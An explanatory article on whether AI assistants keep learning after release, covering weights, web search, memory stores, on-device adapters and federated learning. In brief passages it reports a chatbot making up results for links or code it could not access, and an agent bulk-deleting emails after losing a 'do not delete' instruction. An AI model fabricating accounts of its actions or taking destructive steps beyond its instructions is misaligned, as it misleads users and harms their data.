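# Do AI assistants in everyday devices get smarter by reading the internet? Learning after release, and what it means for deployment and withdrawal

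## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in everyday language. The assistants in phones, speakers, cars and some toys increasingly rely on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and some are bringing smart devices into their homes.

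Many people believe that these assistants read the internet all the time and grow steadily smarter by doing so. This belief often comes with a worry about control: if an assistant keeps changing, nobody can test it properly before it goes on sale or easily withdraw it afterwards. The reasoning has five premises.

1. The assistant is constantly exposed to data from the internet.
2. This exposure changes it lastingly.
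3. The change makes it more capable.
4. The gains accumulate, so the assistant grows steadily smarter while people use it.
5. A system that changes in this way cannot be fully tested beforehand or easily withdrawn.

Each step needs its own evidence, because it can fail even when the one before it holds. Exposure may leave no lasting change, just as a radio is not changed by the broadcasts it receives. A lasting change may not add ability. For example, storing a user's name doesn't make an assistant better at arithmetic. Gains may not accumulate if new ones damage old ones.

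The premise about testing and withdrawal applies only if an assistant keeps learning after release, so it could be true even if no assistant on sale today does so. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi made the point about testing at Davos. Machine learning students are taught early never to mix training with testing. A model that keeps learning after release breaks that rule, and then, in her words, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". The same article describes today's leading models as frozen once released.

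### Why the belief is plausible

Much of what people see fits the claim. Products improve, and an assistant that failed at a task last year may manage it now. Assistants also quote this morning's news. Other everyday software does adapt as people use it. Riemer and Peter (2025), in *AI doesn't really 'learn'*, give Netflix's recommendations as an example, though they add that such systems typically stick to a single task. They say many people they talk to are surprised to hear that ChatGPT does not work the same way.

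The makers' own language encourages this belief. Google sells a thermostat called the Nest Learning Thermostat. TechRadar's *Sam Altman may have had bigger plans* describes the vision of OpenAI's chief executive as an assistant that could "learn from you". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, tells users that the company's models "can improve over time" and that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out. A reader could easily picture a program that gets better during the chat. The same page later describes a slower process, in which OpenAI keeps some of the data, takes steps to reduce the personal information in it, and then uses the resulting datasets for training.

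Assistants can also confirm the mistake in conversation. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024, all with a chatbot that had no web access and no memory of earlier sessions. In 450 of them, about 4 percent, the user asked for something the chatbot could not do, such as opening a link, running code or recalling a previous chat. The researchers acknowledge that some of these users may only have been checking whether it would work. The chatbot refused outright in only a minority of these cases. In others it made up a result, and a user who pastes in a link and gets back a confident summary has good reason to think the chatbot read the page.

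An assistant can also seem to get better as a person keeps using it. In the experiment reported in *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent from session to session, though the effect was small (a standardised size of 0.15). The effect was no different for people whose chatbot gave them no personalised answers, so stored notes about the user do not explain it. The cause might be familiarity with the chatbot or growing skill at asking it questions.

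How many people hold the belief is harder to say. The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025, with a margin of error of 3.2 points, and published the data. Punya Mishra analysed them in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Asked what an AI system is actually doing when it responds to a prompt, respondents divided as follows:

| Answer | Share |
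|---|---|
| "looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| a human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The second answer is the accurate one. 27 percent of regular users chose it, no better than everyone else. Asked how AI systems learned to write, 39 percent correctly answered that they "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles", while 33 percent thought programmers had written down rules.

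Mishra reports no question on whether a chatbot keeps learning after release, so these figures do not measure that belief directly. They do show two ideas that could lead to it. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a database will expect it to keep gaining information, and people who know, correctly, that the model "read" much of the web could easily assume it is still reading.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from interviews with 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory feature worked. Some thought it continuously trained the model on their conversations. Others thought nothing was kept beyond the chat window, and several said they had no idea. Eighteen interviews are too few to estimate how common the belief is, but they show that some people hold it in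 nearly the form set out above.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns input text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The weights are the numbers inside that calculation. Changing them changes the probabilities the model produces for the same question.

Training is any process that changes the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates it with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". An untrained network fills the blank more or less at random. The training software compares the network's prediction with the word that came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. The shifts are meant to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which for a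 single word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The penalty is 0 at *p* = 1, 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 4.6 at *p* = 0.01. After this first phase, called pretraining, developers change the same weights in further rounds that use example answers and human ratings.

A trained model is not a database to which new web pages can be added. OpenAI writes that its models keep no copies of the training text. Lin (2026) is a little more careful in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, writing that the weights hold a lossy compression of the training data and that models sometimes reproduce passages word for word. On either account, a page published today changes nothing in a model whose training ended last year. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

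Inference means running the finished model to produce an answer. The assistant's software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for that answer: standing instructions from the maker, the conversation so far, and perhaps some web pages or stored notes. The model computes probabilities for the next word, the software picks a word and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. This process does not change the weights. Transformer points out that praise does not change them either, and Riemer and Peter conclude that a user therefore cannot correct a mistake for everyone.

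A model can still use its context in a way that looks very much like learning. A model given three examples of an invented code will often apply the code to a fourth, but it can no longer do so once the examples drop out of the context.

Frozen weights are a design choice. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research methods that update some of a model's weights while it answers. The survey distinguishes continual learning from extra computation by whether the change persists. Extra computation can improve one answer but usually leaves the system as it was, whereas continual learning stores something that affects later answers.

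### Three places where a lasting change can sit

If an assistant behaves differently next month, the difference must be stored somewhere. It can be in the weights, in a memory store, or in the surrounding software.

A memory store is a file or database outside the model. The assistant's software saves notes there and copies the relevant ones into the context of later conversations. Engineers often call the surrounding software the harness. It includes the standing instructions, the tools the model can use (a search engine, a calculator, a timer) and the code that connects them. Hou and colleagues count memory as part of the harness, but it is treated separately here because changes to the two affect different people. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, observes that developers mostly change weights and harness for a whole product at once, while memory more commonly belongs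 to one user or organisation. (Chase writes for LangChain, which sells tools for building such systems.) If a speaker stores a note that someone in the house is allergic to nuts, the neighbours' speaker doesn't receive it, whereas new weights would reach both speakers.

"Smarter" in ordinary speech covers both knowledge, meaning the facts a system can state, and capability, meaning the kinds of task it can do. These do not divide neatly between the memory store and the weights, because a memory store can also add to capability. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) received verdicts and corrections on its work and stored what it learned from them in an external memory, with no change to its weights. With the model Mistral Large, its success rate on a single attempt was 2.6 times that of a comparison system that could only look things up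 in a fixed collection. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed.

Frozen weights alone therefore don't rule out an assistant becoming more capable in use. But the agent improved because it got feedback on its own attempts, which is different from being exposed to the internet.

Changes to the harness can also raise performance, but these gains may not add up over time. Makers of assistants regularly replace their models, and a harness refined for one model can lower performance on another. In one experiment in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an automated process refined a harness around Anthropic's Opus model. With Google's Gemini, the refined harness scored 68.41, while the plain harness it started from scored 73.89.

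The way a person uses the system can also change, even if the system itself does not. Lin cites two trials of medical diagnosis with the same model and the same cases. In one, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points above colleagues with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other, researchers reorganised how doctor and model worked together, and accuracy reached 82 to 85 percent, against 75 percent with conventional resources.

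### Where the model runs

A device with an AI assistant may not contain the model. Amazon's Alexa+ runs its language models on Amazon's servers; the speaker detects its wake word, sends the request and plays the reply. Google's Gemini Nano is small enough to run on a Pixel phone, where it can summarise a recording without an internet connection. Apple Intelligence uses a compact model on the iPhone and larger ones on servers for more complex requests.

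When the model is on a server, the company can replace it overnight, and a speaker bought three years ago will give better answers in the morning. The speaker itself has not changed, though it seems to its owner to have learned something. The company may have built the new model without using anything the old one read or heard in the owner's home. A model stored on a phone stays the same until the phone downloads another.

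### One kitchen assistant, asked twice

Suppose a family owns a kitchen assistant and puts two requests to it, once in January and again in July. They ask who won yesterday's election. They also set it a puzzle: three jars carry the labels "red beans", "white beans" and "both", and every label is wrong. How can you label them all correctly after taking a single bean from a single jar? (Take it from the jar marked "both". If the bean is red, that jar holds only red beans. The jar marked "white" must then hold the mixture, and the one marked "red" the white beans.)

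The assistant fails at both in January and gets both right in July, so the family concludes that six months of reading the internet have made it smarter.

The election answer is weak evidence for that. Yesterday's result came after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the winner's name must have been in the context, most likely from a web search. The assistant can now get the news, but it may have been able to in January too, and the search may have failed that day. Either way, the answer reflects knowledge the model had only for that reply. With search switched off, the same model couldn't name the winner. The two questions were also about different elections.

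The puzzle is a better test because solving it requires no new facts. Even so, a right answer in July has several possible explanations besides learning from the web. One is luck, because the software picks words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. If an unchanged model solves this puzzle 60 percent of the time, the chance of a failure in January and a success in July is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent. The puzzle is also old, usually told with fruit, so the assistant may have found the solution online. Someone in the family may have explained the answer in January, and the memory store may have kept it. Or the maker may have installed a new model in April, or changed the software so that the model works through more steps before it replies.

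To tell these apart, the family would need many new puzzles of the same kind, with no published solutions. They would ask the assistant each puzzle several times in both months, with web search and stored notes switched off, and record which model version answered. If the score clearly rose on an unchanged version, that would be hard to explain without a lasting change made during use, either in the weights or in software that the version number does not cover. If the score rose when the version changed, that would suggest the maker's training caused the improvement. To test whether the notes help, the family would repeat the July puzzles with stored notes switched on and see whether the score rose on puzzles the notes had never contained.

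## Looking things up and keeping notes without changing the model

The kitchen assistant most likely needed a web search to name the winner of yesterday's election. According to the second premise, reading the web this way changes an assistant lastingly. Searching is the closest most assistants come to reading the live internet, so if the premise is right, a search should leave a lasting change.

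### One search, step by step

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, includes a worked example about the mathematician Claude Shannon.

1. The developer's software sends the model a question about Shannon's birth, together with a description of the search tool.
2. The model writes a search query, "claude shannon birth date".
3. Anthropic's servers run the query and add the results to the context, among them text from Wikipedia.
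4. The model, now working from a longer context, gives the date as 30 April 1916 and cites the page. For a harder question it may run several more searches first.

Google describes much the same sequence for its Gemini models. In its example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, the model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", and it answers that Spain beat England 2–1, with links to Al Jazeera and UEFA.

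The model does not retain the Wikipedia page after answering. If the user next asks where Shannon grew up, the developer's software has to send back the whole conversation, including the search results, and Anthropic charges for those results again as input. When the user starts a new conversation, the page is no longer in the context.

Assistants also see less of the internet than "reading the internet" suggests. A request for a poem normally doesn't trigger a search. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, the model writes a short program to filter the results, so only the relevant parts enter its context.

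In symbols, the answer *y* is a draw from a probability distribution:

*y* ~ p(*y* | *q*, *c*; *θ*)

Here *q* is the question, *c* is everything else in the context and *θ* is the weights. Suppose that without search results the model gives the election's winner a probability of 0.4, because its training data included old polls. With a news report in *c*, the probability rises to 0.98. The weights are the same in both cases. Once the report leaves the context, the probability drops back to 0.4, where it stayed for a neighbour whose assistant ran no search. Training would replace *θ* with new weights *θ′*, which could make the winner's name probable even with no report in *c*.

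For web search, then, the second premise is false. Memory stores are a harder case, because they do leave something behind.

### Notes that come back

An assistant may add a note to its memory store because the user asks it to. Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* gives the example of a son's shoe size, which a parent can later look up or change by voice. The software may also pick up a preference from an ordinary exchange. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* uses the heading "Continuous Learning", but the examples under it are remembered preferences: recipe searches that fit a household's diet, and a correction that the user makes only once, about whether "Hello" means Adele's song or Lionel Richie's.

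A background process can also produce notes. ChatGPT has had one, known as "dreaming", since April 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. It goes through a user's past chats and selects what seems useful.

A stored note affects the model's answers only after the software copies it into a context. BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* describes a parent who mentions on Tuesday that a daughter is allergic to peanuts and on Friday asks for a bakery for her birthday cake. The model has the same weights on both days, but on Friday it can allow for the allergy because *c* now includes a line about it. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* explains that saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats change as ChatGPT updates what it keeps.

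An assistant can pick the wrong notes to use. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes Claude's memory feature for ending an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. OpenAI's figures for its own system, as given by Windows Report, rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026 for factual recall, and from 55.3 to 71.3 percent for following the user's preferences. OpenAI credits a redesigned memory system for those gains, so they didn't come from ChatGPT learning through its chats.

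Deleting a note removes it from future contexts, so the assistant answers as if nobody had written it. No retraining is needed, because the weights never held the note. Finding every copy can be difficult. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* says that deleting a chat may leave behind a separate memory made from it, and that the same fact may survive in a memory summary, an archived chat, a file or a connected app. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* says that after a user deletes voice recordings and transcripts, the company may keep other records, including remembered preferences and notes.

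OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. If OpenAI trains a later model on a saved memory, deleting the memory afterwards does not change that model's weights.

### Finding where an improvement sits

Search, notes, surrounding software and weights can each raise a score. To find out which of them did, a tester can take the improved assistant and remove them in turn:

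1. Repeat the task with search off.
2. Save a copy of the memory store, empty the store and repeat.
3. Run the same checkpoint in different software, such as the edition from before the improvement.

An improvement that remains after all of this probably comes from a change in the model's weights. The tester can confirm this by running the old and new checkpoints in identical software.

Suppose the family gives its kitchen assistant 100 tasks of each of three kinds in January and 100 new ones of each kind in July, and the maker doesn't change the checkpoint in between. The scores in this table are invented.

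| Task | January | July | July, search off | Notes emptied as well | In January's software as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about this week's news | 20 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dinner plans that suit the family | 30 | 85 | 83 | 35 | 33 |
| Puzzles like the three jars | 40 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 41 |

The news score drops sharply without search, so that gain came from search, which often failed in January. The notes improved the dinner plans. The puzzle score falls only when the model runs in January's software, perhaps because July's version lets it work through more steps before it answers. If the maker had installed a new checkpoint in April and the puzzle score had stayed at 70 in January's software, the new weights would be the likely cause of the improvement.

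Small differences in the table could be due to chance, since with 100 tasks each score has a standard error of up to 5 points. The order in which a tester switches things off can also mislead. For example, a note naming the family's favourite recipe site helps only while search is on, so a tester who switches search off first will credit search with the whole gain. Testing all eight on/off combinations of the three components exposes such dependencies.

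A family could do the first two steps if the product has settings for them. The maker normally has to do the last step, unless the family uses an open-weight model, which anyone can install in software of their choice.

### Learning with frozen weights

The test shows that the better dinner plans come from the notes, but the assistant can still be said to have learned. Users see only its answers, which by the formula above depend on *c* as well as *θ*, so a lasting change to *c* can alter them just as a change to *θ* can. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* likewise defines continual learning by its outcome, a durable improvement that a system in use makes from its own experience, whether in memory, instructions or weights.

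The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further, saying on a podcast that "your agent is just its files" (quoted in Timothy B. Lee, *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, 2026). He argues that an agent will keep its memories and abilities if someone replaces its language model.

The July 2026 study *Learning on the Job*, the source of the 2.6-fold gain mentioned earlier, provides evidence for this view. Its agent handled customer service for a bank. Each of the 97 tasks was a conversation with a simulated customer (another language model with a hidden goal), and the agent succeeded only if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state. It had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. The researchers went through the full set of tasks four times.

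In the baseline condition the agent could search the documents but kept nothing between attempts. In another, it learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a note. In a third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure and had to store a rule of the form "when this situation arises, do this". The researchers also gave each model the finished notes of the other. These are the average success rates:

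| What the agent could use | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents only | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Documents and notes from verdicts | 10.3% | not run |
| Documents and notes from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Documents and the other model's finished notes | 28.9% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks on the first round and 23 on the fourth, while the baseline showed no upward trend. The last row is a real example of the locating test. Some of the improvement carried over when Mistral Large used Sonnet's notes, so that part must have been in the notes. With them, Mistral Large did about as well as Sonnet did without any notes.

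Neither model beat its baseline on its first attempts at tasks, even by the end of the first round, when the store held lessons from most of the other tasks. The researchers suspect that the tasks were too independent of one another for lessons to carry over. Even with corrections, Mistral Large never solved 62 of the 84 tasks it had failed before. When it did solve a task, it succeeded again on the next attempt only 65 percent of the time.

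Mistral Large solved 3.1 percent of the tasks on all four attempts, whether it had no notes or had written its own. This is weaker evidence against self-written notes than it seems, because a task the agent fails at first and then learns to solve doesn't count. With Sonnet's notes, which were complete from the start, the share was 9.3 percent.

The agent may have just been storing answers. The researchers reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time and that the rules also helped another model. But that model faced the same 97 tasks, and the rules had to reproduce key details of the correct solution word for word. The study therefore supports the idea that an agent can learn to handle situations that recur, but it did not test new types of task. The agent's feedback was also always accurate, unlike feedback from real customers. Each condition ran only once, and the researchers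 work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used.

### Could a long enough context replace training?

Notes lose detail, so an alternative is to keep the experience itself in the context. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, discussed the argument for doing this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). People often say a new employee takes six months to become useful. According to the argument, if those six months of experience fitted into the context, and models became good enough at using it, nobody would need to update the weights.

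Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much context a model would need to hold months of experience. A screen recording at two images per second and 250 tokens per image uses 500 tokens a second, so a context of 1 million tokens holds about half an hour. Eight months would need 10 billion tokens. If text were enough, a year of a person's reading and thinking might take only about 35 million. Epoch AI wrote that context lengths were growing thirtyfold a year, but in May 2026 Lee found that the leading models had stayed at around 1 million tokens for the last couple of years.

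Patel's reply begins with memory. As a model processes a context, it stores each token's intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. The cache grows in proportion to the context, and O'Neill and Partridge (2026) point out in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that it soon takes up more memory than the weights. For example, a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes to store them. If it caches 0.33 megabytes per token, the cache becomes larger than the weights at about 430,000 tokens. Ten billion tokens would need 3.3 petabytes.

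He also argues that people learn by compressing what they experience rather than piling up records, and he thinks the compression helps them generalise. Whatever a model works out within a context is lost unless it gets back into the weights. He describes writing an essay with a model whose suggestions were bad for four paragraphs but became good once it had his rewrites to go on. By the end of the session, the model had lost what it had learned about his style. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks better tools and more effort in setting them up could fix much of this.

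The memory objection is weaker than it was. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes a way to prepare a much smaller cache in advance by adjusting its numbers step by step, much as training adjusts weights, while the model's own weights stay frozen. This is useful when many requests refer to the same long text. It is also a form of compression, though it falls far short of distilling months of work into skill.

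Models can also fail to use a long context well. Epoch AI notes that in Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business, some start behaving erratically and lose large sums well before their context is full. Developers therefore tend to keep contexts short and let software summarise or delete older text, but this can remove important instructions. Lee tells of a woman who asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion without deleting any. The summary left out the instruction not to delete, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

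Patel's complaint that lessons are lost applies mainly to the maker, whose next model gains nothing from them. One household's assistant could still do its job well with a long context, if the context were affordable and the model used it reliably. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel still argues that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits what they can do at work, although he expects superintelligence by 2030.

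### Has the assistant become smarter?

If the kitchen assistant's notes make its dinner plans reliably better, one could say it has become smarter. On this view, an agent that completes bank requests it used to fail has gained capability, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

If this is right, the notes count as part of the product. Two smart speakers with the same model version may then differ in ability, and testing that version doesn't establish what either can do. Deleting the notes makes the assistant worse at its job, and copying them can transfer the ability to another assistant. Gradient Flow describes a practical advantage of keeping notes, which is that people can inspect and reverse changes to them more easily than changes to weights.

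The opposite answer is that the notes have improved but the model that reads them has not. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel defines intelligence as sample efficiency, meaning how little data someone needs in a field before working in it competently. By that standard, a smarter assistant would need fewer corrections to master its next job. The bank agent showed no sign of this on first attempts, although its tasks were unrelated to one another, which made them a poor test.

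Lee adds that notes carry only what their writer can put into words. For example, ChatGPT recognised an unpublished essay as his from nine paragraphs but could not explain what in the text identified him. He compares a note-keeping agent to an office that hires a different temp every week and has each one leave written instructions for the next. Patel similarly imagines a series of saxophone students, each of whom tries the instrument once and leaves notes for a successor who has never played. *When Memories Get Good* proposes training models to write and use better notes, with a penalty for length, but its author had not tried it.

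On this second view, an assistant gets smarter only when its maker installs better weights, and the version number is a fair guide to its ability. The two views lead to different predictions about jobs unlike anything in the notes. If an assistant with a full store also did those jobs better than the same assistant with an empty one, it would be hard to call the store just a notebook. *Learning on the Job* did not run that test.

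The notes in these examples mostly record things learned during use, such as a family's diet, a corrected song title or a verdict on a bank transaction. An assistant can also store information from web pages. Andreessen describes an owner who tells an agent to connect to a smart bed and give better advice on sleep. The agent looks up what it needs online and writes whatever the new function requires. Reading the internet has then led to a lasting change, made at the owner's request.

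## What a device can learn by itself

A phone that stores its own language model could in principle do more than keep notes about its owner. It could train the model on the owner's messages or on web pages, which would change the model's weights. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) write that the models on today's phones do not learn from their users' data and that every user gets identical weights. They trained a model on an iPhone to see what such training would require.

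### What runs on the device

Apple (2025) says the model on its phones has about 3 billion parameters, or weights. A weight often takes up 16 bits. Apple compressed most of the weights to 2 bits, so each of those can have only four values: −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, multiplied by a scale factor that many weights share. Apple simulated this rounding during training so the model could adjust to it.

Apple pretrained the model on about 14 trillion tokens. Much of the text came from pages that its web crawler, Applebot, collected, and none of it came from users' private data. The model handles tasks such as summaries and short dialogues, and Apple says it is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

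In June 2026 Apple announced two successors, AFM 3 Core, which still has 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion and runs only on the most capable Apple devices. The full Advanced model stays in flash storage, where a phone keeps its photos, and the software copies the parts it needs for a request into working memory, so only 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at a time. Apple's graders preferred the new Core model's text on 45.6 percent of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3 percent. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, the Advanced model comes with Apple's operating systems in autumn 2026.

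Google's equivalent is Gemini Nano. *On-Device Language Models* (2024) explains that Google made it by distillation (training a small model to imitate larger ones) and compressed it to 4 bits per weight. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (2026) introduce the model on which the next version, Gemini Nano 4, is based. They say the new model is up to four times faster than earlier ones and better at reasoning about time, so it should, for example, work out when to send a reminder ten hours before a 6 p.m. event. Developers could download a preview in April 2026, and Google (2026) planned to launch the finished model on new flagship Android devices later in the year, so some owners will get the better model by buying a new phone.

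*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for language models on flagship phones at roughly 4 billion parameters of 4 bits each, or 2 gigabytes. Computers usually have more memory. A speaker running Alexa+ has no language model to train, because the model runs on Amazon's servers. A car could work either way. If it carried its own model, the same memory calculation would apply, though the car would have a much larger battery.

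### Why training needs more memory than answering

Training a model on a device takes more memory than running it, because the device has to store several extra numbers for each weight it changes. One is the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's error. Adam, a widely used training method, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each step. Together with the weight itself, that makes four numbers, which take 16 bytes at the usual 4 bytes each. Running a 2-bit model takes a quarter of a byte per weight.

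| Job, for a model with 3 billion parameters | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Run it at 2 bits per weight | 3 billion × 0.25 bytes | 0.75 GB |
| Train all of it with Adam | 3 billion × 16 bytes | 48 GB |
| Freeze it and train an adapter 1% of its size | 0.75 GB + 30 million × 16 bytes | 1.23 GB |

These figures are minimums. They leave out the conversation cache and the activations, the intermediate results that training needs to trace an error back to the weights that contributed to it. Apple's model also takes slightly more than 0.75 GB, because one part of it uses 4 bits per weight.

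Even so, the memory requirements in the table are too large for ordinary training of the whole model on a phone. The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of memory, and Geyko and colleagues found that its operating system shut down their app when it used more than about 6 GB. Storing all four numbers at half the precision would still take 24 GB. The phone couldn't train the 2-bit weights directly either, because training changes weights by tiny amounts, and a weight that can only be 0.5 or 1.5 can't move to 0.501. A desktop computer with 64 GB of memory could hold the 48 GB if the activations fitted into the remaining 16 GB.

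An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training can change while the original model stays frozen. The usual kind is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one of the model's tables of weights, *W*, has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, about 4.2 million weights in all. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin tables, *B* with 2,048 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 2,048 columns:

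*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Together *A* and *B* have 32,768 weights, or 0.8 percent as many as *W*. Only these weights need gradients and running averages, which reduces the memory needed for training to an amount a phone can provide.

### One person's adapter, trained on an iPhone

Geyko and colleagues used SmolLM3, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. Its frozen weights alone need about 1.5 GB. During training, the app's peak memory use rose from 1.8 GB with 32-token examples to 4.1 GB with 1,024-token examples. At that length, processing the text took more memory than storing the model. A model with 8 billion parameters exceeded the memory limit at 512 tokens.

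In the main timing test, the phone learned to predict a person's star rating for a product from the text of their review. Three passes over one person's 405 past reviews took 1 hour 44 minutes and used 47 percent of a battery charge. With 987 past reviews, a full battery ran out a little over halfway through. The phone grew hot and lost about half its speed, with most of the slowdown coming within minutes. The app had to stay open with the screen on throughout. Plugging the phone in would solve the battery problem but make it run slightly slower.

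The researchers measured the benefit on a different task, choosing the tag a person would give a film. Across 100 users, adapters trained on the phone raised accuracy from 36.6 to 48.6 percent. But people with long histories supplied most of the test questions and gained most. Averaged by person, the gain was only 2.7 points, and users with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points. Adapters trained on a server for other tasks improved results by less than a point in sorting news and writing headlines, and slightly worsened them in two other tasks.

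The researchers also tried giving each user an adapter trained on somebody else's films. In the same server test, this added 1.2 points, while an adapter trained on the user's own history added 12.7. Most of the gain therefore came from learning one person's habits, and there is no reason to expect it to help with the three-jars puzzle. Training on the device makes a lasting change to the weights and improves the device at a narrow job, but the researchers had first taught the model the general task on a server, using records from many other people.

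A phone could use the same method to train on a small selection of web pages each night, but nothing close to the whole web. At the measured rate of about 0.011 seconds per token, eight hours of training would cover 2.6 million tokens, or about 2,600 pages of 1,000 tokens each. Apple's crawler drew on hundreds of billions of pages. The iPhone would need about 5,000 years of continuous training to get through the 14 trillion tokens on which Apple pretrained its 2025 model.

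### Many phones training one model

One phone has little data and little time, but a company can combine the work of millions. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed a method for this called federated learning. It runs in rounds:

1. A server picks some phones and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains its copy on data stored on that phone.
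3. Each phone sends back its new weights and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the weights, giving more influence to phones with more data, and starts the next round with the result.

In symbols, the average is

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the weights from phone *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of training examples on that phone and *n* is the total across all the phones.

Take three phones and follow a single weight that starts at 0.50. Ana's phone has 100 examples, and training moves the weight to 0.60. Ben's has 300 and moves it to 0.40. Chloe's has 600 and moves it to 0.70. With 1,000 examples in total, the server computes

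*w* = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60

All three phones then receive a weight of 0.60. Ben's phone ends up with a higher weight than it started with, although his own data pulled the weight down. Federated learning produces one model for everybody, so it can make Ben's keyboard worse at predicting what he types.

McMahan and colleagues trained two neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on different data, and then averaged their weights. The averaged network did better across the full dataset than either network alone if both had started from the same weights, but it performed badly if they had started from different random weights. The server therefore sends every phone the same model at the start of each round.

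Keeping the data on the phone does not make it fully private. According to the same paper, updates from some simple models reveal exactly which words the user typed.

### How Google's keyboard does it

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, is the best-documented product to use federated learning. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the proof of concept to 2017. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of Apple's. The models suggest the next word and rank possible corrections. Google pretrained them on public web pages and then ran hundreds or thousands of federated rounds, each with at least 6,500 phones. A phone took part only under certain conditions, such as when it was charging and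 on an unmetered connection.

To protect users, Google limits how far any one phone can move the model. Each phone multiplies its update Δ by min(1, *C*/‖Δ‖), where *C* is a fixed cap and ‖Δ‖ is the update's overall size. With a cap of 5, an update of size 10 shrinks by half and one of size 3 stays unchanged. Google then adds random noise, scaled to seven times the cap, as it sums the updates. The noise hides what any single phone contributed but largely averages out across thousands of phones. The method offers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can depend on whether a given phone took part. Google's version also drops the weighting by data size, so a person who types all day counts no more than anyone else.

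Google compared the new models with the old ones among real users. In German, next-word predictions were right 12.49 percent more often, and people picked a suggestion 8.28 percent more often. But the German model replaced an older type that predicts from counts of short word sequences, so some of the gain may come from switching to a neural network. In US English, where the new model replaced another neural network, accuracy rose by 0.11 percent, people picked suggestions 0.39 percent less often, and the main benefit was privacy. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that key typing measures improve by 3 to 13 percent when Google adapts small models to the way people type. They also report that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in use that had learned from user data was trained with federated learning and differential privacy.

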